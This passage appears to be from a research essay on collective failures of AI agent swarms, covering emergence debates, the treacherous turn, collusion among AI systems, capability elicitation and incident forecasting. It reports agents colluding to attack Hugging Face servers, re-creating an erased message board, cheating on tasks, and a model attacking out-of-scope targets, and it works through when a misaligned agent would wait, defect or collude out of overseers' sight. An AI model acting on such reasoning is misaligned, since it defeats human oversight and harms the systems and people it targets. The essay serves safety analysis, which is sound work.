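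A hundred copies of one model may not make a hundred independent attempts, because they could all get stuck on the same step. Failed attempts can also alert people. If staff noticed one failed attempt in ten and then shut the agents down, the agents would succeed first only 23% of the time at *p* = 0.7, even with unlimited attempts.

Sharing partial results helps a group more than extra attempts do. If ten agents work alone at *p* = 0.7, there is a 25% chance that at least one of them completes all ten steps. If they can pass on each solved step, so that everybody continues from there, the group needs only one success among ten tries at each step. It then finishes with probability

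(1 − 0.3^10)^10 ≈ 99.99%.

A message board alone could turn a rare failure into a near certainty, even though the agents are no better at any single step. Something similar happened when one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and announced it to the rest. The agents also differed in what they were allowed to do, and a group can get past a step if just one member is willing to take it. In the discussion of *No amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us*, a forum post, a commenter points out that agents with weaker cybersecurity controls served as proxies for agents that were supposed to behave better.

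Researchers can check this explanation by measuring how often agents succeed at each step. The product of those rates should predict how often agents finish all the steps, and the logs of weaker agents should contain many attempts that stopped partway. If the weaker agents never tried, the failure must have been absent for another reason.

### Jumps that come from scoring

In the table, the number of completed steps rises fairly evenly, while the success rate of a single attempt barely changes at first and then rises sharply. A test that counts only complete success would therefore show a sudden jump where a test that gives partial credit would show steady progress. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of the sudden gains in language models are due to all-or-nothing scoring.

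*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, as did Google's LaMDA models below 68 billion. Some training methods also worked only above a certain size. Teaching models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved much larger ones. By analogy, a message channel might distract weak agents and help strong ones.

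The most useful example for forecasters in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later succeeded with 540 billion parameters and no such redesign. Failure at the largest size tried so far can therefore be mistaken for a permanent limit.

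Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring partly explained the sudden jumps. A test that demands an exact match gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so a model can improve gradually without its score rising. On six tasks, they also measured the models' loss, which falls as a model assigns more probability to the right answer. The loss fell with size even among small models whose accuracy was close to chance. But they couldn't predict from the loss at what size accuracy would rise sharply.

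Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo went further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of measure. Suppose successive models get each digit of a five-digit answer right 50%, 80% and 95% of the time. They will get the whole answer right 3%, 33% and 77% of the time. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored addition problems to give credit for partly correct answers, and found gradual, predictable improvement. They also made abilities appear to emerge in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable measure. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that testing only a few models makes such a curve look even more like a jump.

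Scoring doesn't seem to explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, where a model doesn't have to get a long string of symbols right. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues scored models on two multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the correct answer, instead of the usual marks. Performance still stayed flat until a model's loss on its training text fell below a certain level, and then improved.

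Some abrupt changes also happen inside a single model during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much a model's predictions benefit from earlier text. In every model with more than one layer, this benefit rose from less than 0.15 units to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion word fragments of training. The rise coincided with the formation of circuits that continue patterns from earlier in a text. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found several continuous measures that changed abruptly at the same time. Testing for similar changes in coordination would require versions of one model saved throughout training, but most comparisons of agent groups use finished models.

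The dispute is partly about what counts as a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues measured emergence by dividing the total gain by the median gain from one model to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total gain is 85 points and the median gain is 10, so the result is 8.5. That is too low to count as emergence by Schaeffer and colleagues' standard, even though the last model scored 70 points higher than the third. *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested in October 2026.

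*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers use "emergent" to describe a sudden jump, while others use it to describe an ability that nobody explicitly trained. The unauthorised communication between OpenAI's agents was emergent in the second, looser sense, but that doesn't mean it appeared suddenly.

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about test scores, a failure can still appear suddenly when the harm itself is all-or-nothing. If stealing a company's data takes ten steps, attackers who complete only nine may get nothing. A score that gave partial credit would show the attackers improving steadily, but the number of successful thefts would still jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that it matters what a measure means for mastering the task, as well as whether it is smooth.

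Price fixing is different, because customers lose a little when prices rise a little. Suppose four generations of agents charge 5%, 10%, 15% and 21% above the competitive price, and researchers count this as a cartel only above 20%. Their results would show a jump in the fourth generation, but customers would have been losing money since the first. If the researchers rescored the same runs by price, the jump would disappear, which would show that it came from the 20% cutoff. Giving credit for partial progress towards a break-in can't remove the jump in harm, but it can give developers time to prepare.

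### Waiting until success is likely

Scoring partial success gives no warning if agents don't try until they can succeed. Bostrom called this possibility the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI system whose goals conflict with ours has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, since people would otherwise correct it or shut it down. That reason disappears once the system is strong enough to get what it wants despite resistance. A system with good goals would also behave well while it was weak, so we can't use good behaviour at that stage to tell the two apart.

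The argument can be put as a simple bet. If an agent gains *G* by succeeding and loses *L* by failing, it should act only when its chance of success is above

*L* / (*G* + *L*).

An agent with nine times as much to lose as to gain should act only if its chance of success is at least 90%. If success requires ten steps to work, each must be about 99% reliable. At 98%, the agent would succeed 82% of the time, but it doesn't try. At 99%, it always tries and succeeds 90% of the time. The agent's success is the collective failure being measured, so the failure rate jumps from 0% to 90% when each step becomes one percentage point more reliable. Agents that tried regardless of the odds would already have succeeded 35% of the time when each step was 90% reliable, giving people much earlier warning.

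Steinhardt, whose definition of emergence Wei and colleagues adapted, argued in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023) that training could produce sudden deception. He based this on two trends: abilities that help a model do better in training tend to appear eventually, and larger models tend to replace simple strategies with more complex ones that work better. When people reward answers they like, a model can earn the reward by giving a good answer or by fooling them. A model that is bad at fooling people earns more reward by being honest, until it becomes good enough at deception to earn more that way.

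If an honest answer earns an average reward of 0.8, and a deceptive one earns 1 when it works and −1 when somebody notices, deception has the higher average reward only if it works over 90% of the time. A small rise in its success rate, from just below 90% to just above, could therefore switch training from discouraging deception to encouraging it. Because the training process does the selecting, this model doesn't have to plan ahead or hide a lasting goal, unlike Bostrom's system.

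Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* extends the worry to many copies of one model. In the story, a company, Magma, trains a model, Alex, in a laboratory and then puts many copies to work. Magma can punish bad behaviour it discovers, even long afterwards. But if the copies gained enough control to stop Magma from changing their rewards, the threat of punishment would no longer deter them. A takeover could then be the best way to get high rewards, although the same training had favoured obedience until then.

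When an action needs several agents, each must also expect enough of the others to join. Suppose a plan succeeds if enough of 20 agents take part, and one of them wants a 90% chance of success before joining. If all 20 are needed, that agent must be more than 99% sure of each of the other 19, assuming they decide independently. If only ten of the others are needed, being 70% sure of each is enough, since at least ten will then join 97% of the time. A group of able agents could therefore stay inactive for a long time because its members were unsure of one another, then act together after one message or visible success removed the doubt, without any change in their skills.

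Trying to remove that doubt can also expose a plan. If an agent approaches 19 others and each has a 5% chance of telling a human, the plan stays secret only 38% of the time. In that respect, a treacherous turn would be harder for a group than for a single agent. Copies of one model might avoid this risk by predicting one another without talking, and models already do well at games that require this. Wijk and colleagues also found no agent that alerted a human during the Hugging Face incident, so 5% may be too high for some groups.

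A treacherous turn may also be less sudden than in the simple calculation. Agents won't judge their chances perfectly, and early ones may be bad at planning. If one in a thousand wrongly believes it can succeed, a company running 10,000 agents should see about ten premature attempts. Agents of limited power might prefer to bargain with people, because a system can only expect to take what it wants by force if it is far stronger than everybody else combined. Bostrom's argument is most worrying if agents become much more powerful in a short time, leaving few weak ones to make revealing mistakes.

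To test for strategic waiting, researchers could keep the agents' abilities fixed and vary only how likely success seems or how many willing partners an agent can see. If agents hold back when the odds look low and act when they look high, skill alone can't explain the change. The Hugging Face agents don't fit strategic waiting well, because they took large risks for uncertain benefits and posted their plans on a board that OpenAI could have read.

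### Whether diverse systems would collude

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can prevent AI systems from colluding, even if they are superintelligent and we can't trust any of them individually. He proposes using many different systems to suggest answers and many others to criticise them, so that a single critic could expose a deception. Whether collusion works then depends on conditions that the designers control. Drexler, who reprinted the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, lists conditions that help or hinder it:

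| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few agents have to take part | Many agents have to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| Agents have similar histories and goals | Agents have different histories and opposing goals |
| Any two agents can communicate freely | Designers limit who can communicate with whom |
| Agents decide repeatedly and see one another's actions | Agents decide once and see little of what others do |
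| All the agents know that these conditions hold | Agents don't share knowledge of their strategic situation |

Drexler thinks designers have practical reasons to prefer the right-hand column anyway. Varied systems produce better suggestions, independent critics catch more mistakes, and fixed models that handle one problem at a time give more stable results. He also recommends dividing large projects between systems that propose plans, people who choose among them with advice from AI, and other systems that carry out the chosen plans and check the results. In 2025 he still described better alignment as extraordinarily important, partly because it makes AI more useful, but he rejected the idea that safety has to wait for a breakthrough in it.

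Critics reply that a designer can't count on outwitting systems much smarter than people. If 20 such systems would all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, they may find a way to cooperate that nobody anticipated. They might predict one another's choices by simulating how the others reason, and cooperate only with those likely to cooperate in return. Closing the obvious channels between them wouldn't prevent that. People might be left out of this cooperation because they couldn't make similar predictions about the AI systems.

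Giving the systems different goals may not be enough either. Imagine two systems that each value control of the world at 1 and anything else at 0. If people stay in charge, both get 0. If the systems take over together and toss a coin for control, each gets 0.5 on average, so they have a reason to cooperate even though they want entirely different things. That reason disappears only if their goals are exactly opposed. If each system values its own control at 1 and its rival's at −1, the coin toss is worth 0, the same as leaving people in charge. Current training methods are far too imprecise to guarantee exactly opposed goals.

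Defenders of Drexler's approach answer that high intelligence doesn't guarantee a successful conspiracy. If people would stop using any system exposed as lying, a system may save itself by being the first to tell the truth. A system could also gain by siding with people against its rivals. Critics would need to show why an alliance of AI systems is more likely than these alternatives. Some people who accept Drexler's case for large, carefully designed groups still expect collusion to become almost certain when only two very capable systems check each other.

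Evidence from current agents supports parts of Drexler's list. Three DeepSeek sellers settled on a high price but five didn't, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals blocked most of the secret alliances that some other models attempted. But many agents still worked together to attack Hugging Face. Their number did little to prevent collusion when other conditions favoured it: most ran on the same model, they could all use one board, they saw one another's results, and the attack could continue without those that refused.

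Drexler's argument is about what designers could build, so a swarm in a badly isolated test doesn't refute it. But the incident shows that companies won't always choose the safer conditions. Copies of one model are cheaper to train and manage than a mixture of models. If Drexler is right, the level of ability a group needs to collude depends heavily on its design, and a developer could lower that threshold without noticing by giving similar agents a shared workspace.

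### A shared situation that turns many agents

Agents can also start misbehaving together without having waited for the right moment. An agent can behave well in most situations and badly in a particular one, such as a test it is strongly motivated to pass. Anderson argues that many people instead picture misalignment as a goal that an agent secretly pursues in every situation. If copies of the same model meet the same triggering situation, many may misbehave at once. Anderson calls these events "sudden turns" and describes two ways they could happen.

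Ideas or behaviour can spread from agent to agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning almost stopped this, but Anderson suggests that their result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would arise and spread in a real swarm. The hidden associations that Weckbecker and colleagues studied would be harder to filter, because the messages that carried them looked harmless.

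A small committed group can also move a much larger one. *Indirect tipping* (Baronchelli, 2026) tested how large a minority must be to replace a choice shared by a population of language-model agents. Researchers usually measure how many committed agents it takes to move a population directly from one choice to another. Baronchelli found that going through an intermediate choice could require fewer, sometimes avoiding the need for a majority, and could reach outcomes that a direct attempt couldn't. In a hypothetical case, moving a population from A to C might take 40% of its agents, while moving it from A to B and then from B to C might take 15% each time. Testing only the direct route would then make the population look much safer than it was. Since the threshold depends on which alternatives are available, adding a new option could make an old agreement fragile without changing any agent.

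Agents can also start to misbehave without contacting one another, if they all read or use the same thing. Anderson's examples are a company's central code repository and a popular website. A hidden trigger or persuasive text there could affect every agent that came across it. Suppose that 2,000 agents work in one repository, and that a particular comment would lead one in ten to misbehave. Before anyone adds the comment, all 2,000 could pass a test. Afterwards, about 200 would misbehave as soon as they read it, although their skills and general goals had not changed.

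Neither route requires a conspiracy, so Anderson concludes that developers can't rule out a sudden turn by showing that their models lack consistent goals across situations. He recommends always monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, so that the same trigger is less likely to affect both. He considers correlated failures less dangerous than agents deliberately coordinating towards a hidden goal. Anderson finds Anthropic's August 2026 risk report generally thoughtful about misalignment that depends on context, but thinks it underestimates how widespread such failures could be.

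When agents' behaviour changes suddenly, the timing can help identify the cause. If the behaviour passes between agents, it should appear first in those in contact with the earliest cases. If it comes from a shared environment, even unconnected agents should change when they meet the same feature. Researchers could test this by showing the feature to isolated copies. A shared environment would also explain why a failure appears on a particular day rather than with a new model. Both causes may have contributed to the Hugging Face incident, since the agents shared impossible tasks as well as a message board.

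### Why ambitious agents might form swarms

Anderson also claims that swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. The argument loosely follows Hu and Mallen's post on indirect takeover risk from agent swarms. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power, skills and permissions than it has, so it is more likely to get stuck alone and recruit others. The Hugging Face agents mostly looked for partners after getting stuck, which is consistent with this part of the argument.

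The effect should grow as agents improve, because fewer of them will need help with ordinary tasks. Suppose that 1% of agents have very ambitious goals and get stuck 90% of the time, while the rest get stuck 5% of the time. Ambitious agents then make up 15% of those looking for help. If better models get stuck on ordinary tasks only 0.5% of the time, that share rises to 65%. But only about a quarter as many agents would look for help in total, so swarms might become rarer as well as more ambitious. The calculation also assumes that some agents have such goals.

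Anderson suggests that swarms could also become more ambitious after they form. If agents sometimes acquire new goals, the agents with more ambitious goals would have more reason to seek influence and spread those goals. He calls this part more speculative. We don't know whether ambitious goals would spread better than modest ones if agents promoted both equally hard, how strong this spread could become, or whether it could reach the monitors.

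The incident gives little evidence of this kind of drift, since the swarm stayed focused on passing its cybersecurity tests. Clark also describes a swarm of Google DeepMind agents that began to cheat and counter-cheat while working on maths problems. Neither passing tests nor cheating at maths is an especially ambitious goal, so agents can cause trouble together without having one.

Anderson also expects shutdowns to favour persistent and well-hidden swarms, like the one that set up a new message board after OpenAI unknowingly erased the first. Records of such events could enter the training data of future models and make them more likely to form swarms, though Anderson doesn't expect a large effect. But a persistent swarm need not have ambitious goals. Even very capable agents with modest goals will have a reason to look for help as long as developers assign them impossible tasks.

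## What a clean test result shows

Suppose a developer runs a simulated market 300 times and never sees the agents fix prices. The agents may be unable to reach an agreement, or able but unwilling. The test may be flawed, for instance if the agents had no good way to contact one another. Or price fixing may be too rare to show up in 300 runs. Only inability would place the group below a threshold of coordination ability. In the other cases, the same model could fix prices if someone changed the prompt, gave the agents a better way to communicate or ran more simulations.

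The main way to tell these cases apart is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or training to bring out the most a model can do.

### What 300 runs can rule out

If each run has a chance *p* of price fixing and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs is (1 − *p*)^300. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

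After 300 clean runs, the true rate of price fixing could be zero, but it could also be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 cases in a million runs. For large tests, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean runs. If price fixing happened once in 10,000 runs, a 300-run test would miss it 97% of the time.

The limit is weaker for groups of agents because their runs are seldom independent. Ten agents in one market count as a single run, so testing 300 agents in groups of ten provides only 30 runs and a limit of about 10%. Runs can also share a scenario. If a developer repeats ten scenarios 30 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether agents collude, the repeats add no information and the limit is 26%. Agents may also leave messages that connect one run to the next, as they did on OpenAI's server.

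In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl avoided these problems by giving each group its own random seed and task, with no shared state. But the limit applies only to the model, prompt and kind of task tested.

### Hidden abilities in single models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do the task well. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't, because the dictionary supplies the missing capability. Nobody can try every prompt, so it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability.

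Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether training can reveal a model's hidden abilities. They first trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they trained these locked models on good answers, without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also recovered hidden ability on other kinds, including some with a different password.

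The method worked less well when the examples were often wrong or the model couldn't imitate them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, could still recover most of the ability when the examples were weaker, as long as they weren't too weak and the researchers could recognise a good answer. Good examples may be hard to find for collective failures, since no human expert can demonstrate how several hundred agents should organise themselves. Transcripts from groups of a stronger model might work instead, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to get them from.

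Training also doesn't measure what tools can add. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out in 2024 that some models failed without tools but succeeded in a better set-up. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and adds that a model may underperform strategically during evaluation. Developers don't always show that they have tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools as elicitation methods, but gave no evidence that these methods would match the efforts of people trying to misuse the model.

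Scores for recent models from the Chinese company Moonshot show roughly how large the gap is now. The table combines scores from the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) with those Kimi published for K2.6 and, in Kimi (2026), for K3.

| Test and change | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), adding tools | 30.1 → 50.2 | 34.7 → 54.0 | 43.5 → 56.0 |
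| BrowseComp (web research), clearing or condensing old text when memory fills up | 60.6 → 74.9 | – | 90.4 → 91.2 |

Tools still raise scores a lot, but managing the model's memory now makes almost no difference for K3, which can hold about four times as much text as K2.5. Changing the software that runs K3 as an agent also moved its score on a coding test by only 0.2 points. An elicitation method can therefore become less important as developers build its benefits into the model. But these models were trying to do well, so the scores don't measure how much ability a model might hide if it were reluctant to do well.

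### Prompts that change how a group works

For groups, elicitation has to bring out joint behaviour as well as individual skill. In Riedl's experiment, ten agents each choose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk, don't know the size of the group, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 53 and everybody chooses 5, the total is 50. If everybody then moves up to 6, the total is 60, and identical agents could alternate between 50 and 60 forever. To reach 53, they need to choose different numbers, for example three choosing 6 and seven choosing 5.

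Riedl compared plain instructions with two other prompts. One gave each agent a persona, with details like a name, occupation and personality. The other added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. With GPT-4.1 and 200 groups per prompt, the success rates didn't differ significantly, but personas led agents to take on more distinct roles, and the added instruction strengthened this effect. The choices of three agents helped to predict the whole group's next error only when the prompt included that instruction, which suggests that the agents' behaviour had become linked.

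A test that recorded only success would have missed these changes. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) stresses that performance in this experiment improved only when agents were aligned with one another and different enough to complement one another. A prompt can therefore increase coordination without increasing success.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running about 100 groups per prompt. The table shows how often they found the target.

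| Model | Plain instructions | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |

With this many groups, a difference of less than about 14 points between two success rates near 60% could easily be due to chance. Personas clearly helped Qwen3 and probably helped Gemini, but the improvement for Llama 70B is uncertain. There is no good evidence that either prompt helped Llama 8B, the weakest model. Riedl attributes Llama 8B's failure to a limited ability to reason about others. The large gap between the two Llama models persisted under both prompts, which is consistent with an ability threshold, but training might have helped the smaller model where prompting didn't.

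A tester could easily mistake a fixable problem for inability. For example, when the feedback seemed contradictory, Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the others might be doing. Riedl made the runs more reliable by adding a one-line instruction telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

Written advice can also help a model direct other agents. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as orchestrators that create their own sub-agents. They summarised what had worked for GPT-5.4, the strongest orchestrator, and gave this advice to four other models. Scores rose in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for writing long surveys rose from 40.5 to 51.4. But the advice came from runs on the same benchmark, so some of it may not help with other work.

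Two of the ten models, Doubao Seed 1.8 and Qwen3-30B, scored zero at finding the causes of software faults. But there were only 50 examples, and a model with a success rate of almost 6% could have failed them all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.5 on the same task, so the zeros don't show that the other two models lack an ability that Sonnet has.

### Training a model to direct other agents

Training is a stronger form of elicitation than advice. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to direct a swarm by rewarding an orchestrator with

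λ₁ · (creating sub-agents) + λ₂ · (finishing subtasks) + (quality of the result),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of two bonuses. Only the orchestrator learned, while its sub-agents were earlier, frozen versions of the model. Without the bonus for creating sub-agents, the orchestrator could settle into doing everything itself, which *Kimi K2.5* calls serial collapse. The bonus for finishing subtasks discouraged it from creating sub-agents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot gradually reduced both bonuses to zero, so that in the end only the result mattered.

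Serial collapse matters for testing because a model that never recruits helpers may just have a habit of working alone. During training, the orchestrator's accuracy and its use of parallel agents both rose smoothly.

K2.5's trained swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 60.6% for a single agent. But a single agent that cleared its memory when it filled up scored 74.9%, which reduces the swarm's advantage from 17.8 points to 3.5. K2.6's swarm, which could use up to 300 sub-agents instead of 100, had an advantage of 3.1 points on the same test. K2.5's swarm also scored 6.3 points higher than a single agent on WideSearch, another web research test, and 16.7 points higher on Moonshot's own tests, which favour work that agents can do in parallel. All these comparisons are between a trained swarm and a single agent, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the training.

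Training a model to coordinate can also change what it tends to do, as OpenAI suspects its own multi-agent training did. A developer who trains a model this way for a test may therefore create some of the behaviour the test was meant to measure.

### Predicting where an ability will appear

Training can also help researchers predict abilities that current models don't yet show. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that training models on a task made the ability appear in weaker models. With more training examples, it appeared in still weaker ones. By measuring this shift, they could estimate how capable a model would need to be to show the ability without task-specific training.

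They described a model's performance as

*A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the model's loss on its original training text, which falls as models improve. Performance stays at the guessing level *B* until the loss drops below *E*, and then rises with slope *A*. The point *E* depends on the number of training examples *D*:

*E*(*D*) = *k* · (log *D*)^α + *C*.

Snell and colleagues estimated *k*, α and *C* from models with 3 billion parameters, which performed at or near the guessing level. They then reduced *D* to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt and checked the prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

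The predictions were accurate on all four tests. On an exam covering many subjects, they worked for models trained with up to 4.3 times as much computation. The limit was 3.9 times for school maths, but only about twice for common-sense questions and grammar. Snell and colleagues also predicted that Llama 2 would begin to solve hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but they couldn't check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

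To apply the method to price fixing, researchers could train weaker models on different numbers of transcripts in which sellers reach and keep an agreement. They would then find the weakest model whose groups succeed after each amount of training, and extrapolate to no training. This might work for the skill of reaching agreements, but there are several obstacles:

- Transcripts of price fixing would teach agents to want a cartel as well as how to run one. It would be better to train them on harmless tasks that need the same skill, such as agreeing on how to share a budget, and then tell them to fix prices in the test.
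- Snell and colleagues compared versions of similar models saved during training. Models from different companies may coordinate differently even if they have the same loss, and outsiders rarely have access to the saved versions.
- A collective failure often needs several skills at once. Snell and colleagues warn that training on one task may be less effective for agents that have to combine many skills.

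Even a successful prediction would cover only what agents are able to do. A developer could learn from it when agents would be able to run a cartel if asked, but not how often they would start one without being asked.

### Thresholds that move

Suppose five generations of a model play the market game with a neutral prompt, and only the fourth and fifth fix prices. If a better prompt leads the second and third to fix prices too, they already had the ability, and the original threshold reflected the prompt or the models' willingness. If the first three generations still don't fix prices after good advice and training, an ability threshold becomes much more plausible.

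A threshold can be real even if training moves it. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, training shifted the point where abilities appeared, but models below the new point still performed at about chance. It therefore helps to report two thresholds, one for agents with ordinary prompts and one for agents after the best available elicitation. The ordinary threshold matters most for accidents, and the elicited one for deliberate misuse. If the two are far apart, a new prompt or tool could cause a failure even if the model stays the same.

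The elicited threshold depends on the methods researchers have tried so far. A threshold that remains when agents are given personas and written advice may still disappear with training, as might have happened with Llama 8B.

### A test that separates the causes

A test of price fixing could vary five things separately:

| What varies | Possible settings | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
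| Model | Five generations, close together in skill | Ability, along with changes in training |
| Prompt | Neutral, asked to consider the others, told to fix prices | Willingness and the effect of elicitation |
| Channel | Public prices only, or private messages as well | Opportunity |
| Group size | 3, 5 or 8 sellers | How much harder agreement is in larger groups |
| Reasoning effort | Low, medium or high, with the same number of rounds | The effect of thinking longer before each move |

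The number of rounds should stay fixed, because longer runs also give agents more chances to find one another, as happened at OpenAI. Minor settings should stay fixed too. In Riedl's preliminary runs, raising the setting that controls a model's randomness from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%, while each extra agent reduced them by about 8%.

Testing every combination would take 5 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 270 conditions, or 81,000 runs at 300 each. A smaller test would start from one standard set-up and change one setting at a time for every model. That takes eight conditions per model and 12,000 runs in total. It would show whether more sellers or a missing channel moves the threshold, but it could miss effects that require two changes at once, such as private messages mattering only in large groups.

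The groups without a communication channel should be as large as those with one. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), swarms of 5, 18 or 48 agents did better at a physics problem than isolated agents with the same instructions, quota and tools. But the study compared each swarm with only two isolated agents, so the largest swarm had 24 times as many agents searching for a good result.

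Researchers can check the test by telling the agents to fix prices. If even the strongest model fails when told to, the market may be too hard or the channel may not work, and a clean result under the neutral prompt means little. If the agents fix prices only when told to, they can do it but aren't inclined to, at least under the neutral prompt. If only the weaker models fail, researchers can train them on the stronger models' agreements and test them again.

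These checks of ability need few runs. If agents succeed half the time when told to fix prices, the chance of no success in 20 independent runs is about one in a million. Most of the testing can then use the neutral prompt, where even thousands of runs could miss a rare failure.

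## Forecasting collective risk as agents improve

A failure too rare to appear in a few thousand test runs can still happen every week once companies run agents millions of times. To forecast it, we need to know how skill affects the failure rate, how many groups of agents will run, and how many of those groups will have a reason and an opportunity to fail together.

### Five numbers that multiply

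For a failure that agents bring about on purpose, such as an unauthorised attack, the expected number of incidents per month is

*N* · *m* · *h* · *q* · *s*.

*N* is the number of groups running, *m* is the share with a motive, and *h* is the share of those that also have a channel. The propensity *q* is how often a group with both uses the channel for something its developer didn't allow, and *s* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Each share is measured only among the groups counted by the previous one, so we can multiply them even if motives and channels tend to occur together.

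In a hypothetical example, the agents become twice as likely to succeed while the company runs ten times as many groups.

| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Groups per month | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with a motive | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those with a channel | 5% | 5% |
| Share of those that use it | 2% | 2% |
| Attempts that succeed | 10% | 20% |
| Expected incidents per month | 0.1 | 2 |

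Incidents rise from about one every ten months to one every two weeks. Greater skill alone would have doubled the rate, and the extra deployments alone would have multiplied it by ten, so growth in deployments is the main cause of the increase.

We can do this calculation roughly for the Hugging Face incident, using figures from the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the METR researchers who investigated it. Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the low end of the "tens of thousands" that Cotra mentions. If 35% had impossible tasks, 7,000 had a strong motive to cheat. About 1,200 agents used the message board, nearly all of them with impossible tasks, so about 17% of the 7,000 found it. Of the agents who used the board, 58%, or about 700, joined the attack, so finding the board limited participation more than willingness to join did. If every agent with an impossible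 task had found the board and joined at the same rate, about 4,000 would have taken part.

An average channel share doesn't show whether failures will be spread out or clustered. A share of 5% could mean that one group in twenty always has a channel, or that all the groups have one at the same time, 5% of the time. Both give the same expected number of incidents, but in the second case a company would see long quiet periods and then many failures at once. A single shared server, like OpenAI's in the same incident, is closer to the second case.

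### How the forecast depends on the shape

The example assumed that success rises gradually with skill. The next table keeps the tenfold growth in deployments, which gives ten attempts per month, and replaces the last term with each of the four possible shapes. For failures caused by clumsiness, *s* is the chance that joint work goes wrong, and the earlier terms give the number of times it could.

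| How the failure depends on skill | Chance of failure now | Chance after skill doubles | Incidents per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises gradually | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| Jumps at a threshold between the two generations | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| Falls steadily | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Rises, then falls | 10% | 10%, after a peak of 40% | 1, after a peak of about 2 |

In the third row, each group becomes safer, yet the company has five times as many incidents as before. In the last row, the two generations have the same failure rate, and a forecaster who tested only those would miss the worse period between them. (The peak of two incidents assumes that deployments had grown fivefold by then.)

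Deployments contribute more than skill in every row, though only slightly more in the second. Skill would contribute more only if the chance of failure rose more than tenfold, which is possible only if it starts below 10%. If it jumped from 0.1% to 90%, skill would multiply incidents by 900, and the tenfold growth in deployments would bring the total increase to 9,000-fold. The threshold claim therefore matters most to a forecaster when the present failure rate looks negligible.

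Propensity can change by more than either skill or deployments did in the first example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Astra worked on hard simulated hacking tasks with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. That thirtyfold drop would more than cancel a tenfold increase in deployments. The test involved single agents in a simulation, but it illustrates how much a forecast can depend on the wording of a prompt.

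Skill also affects the earlier terms. Better agents get stuck less often, so they have fewer motives, but they are also better at finding or making channels. If they got stuck half as often and found or made channels twice as often, the two changes would cancel out.

### Extrapolating from a few generations

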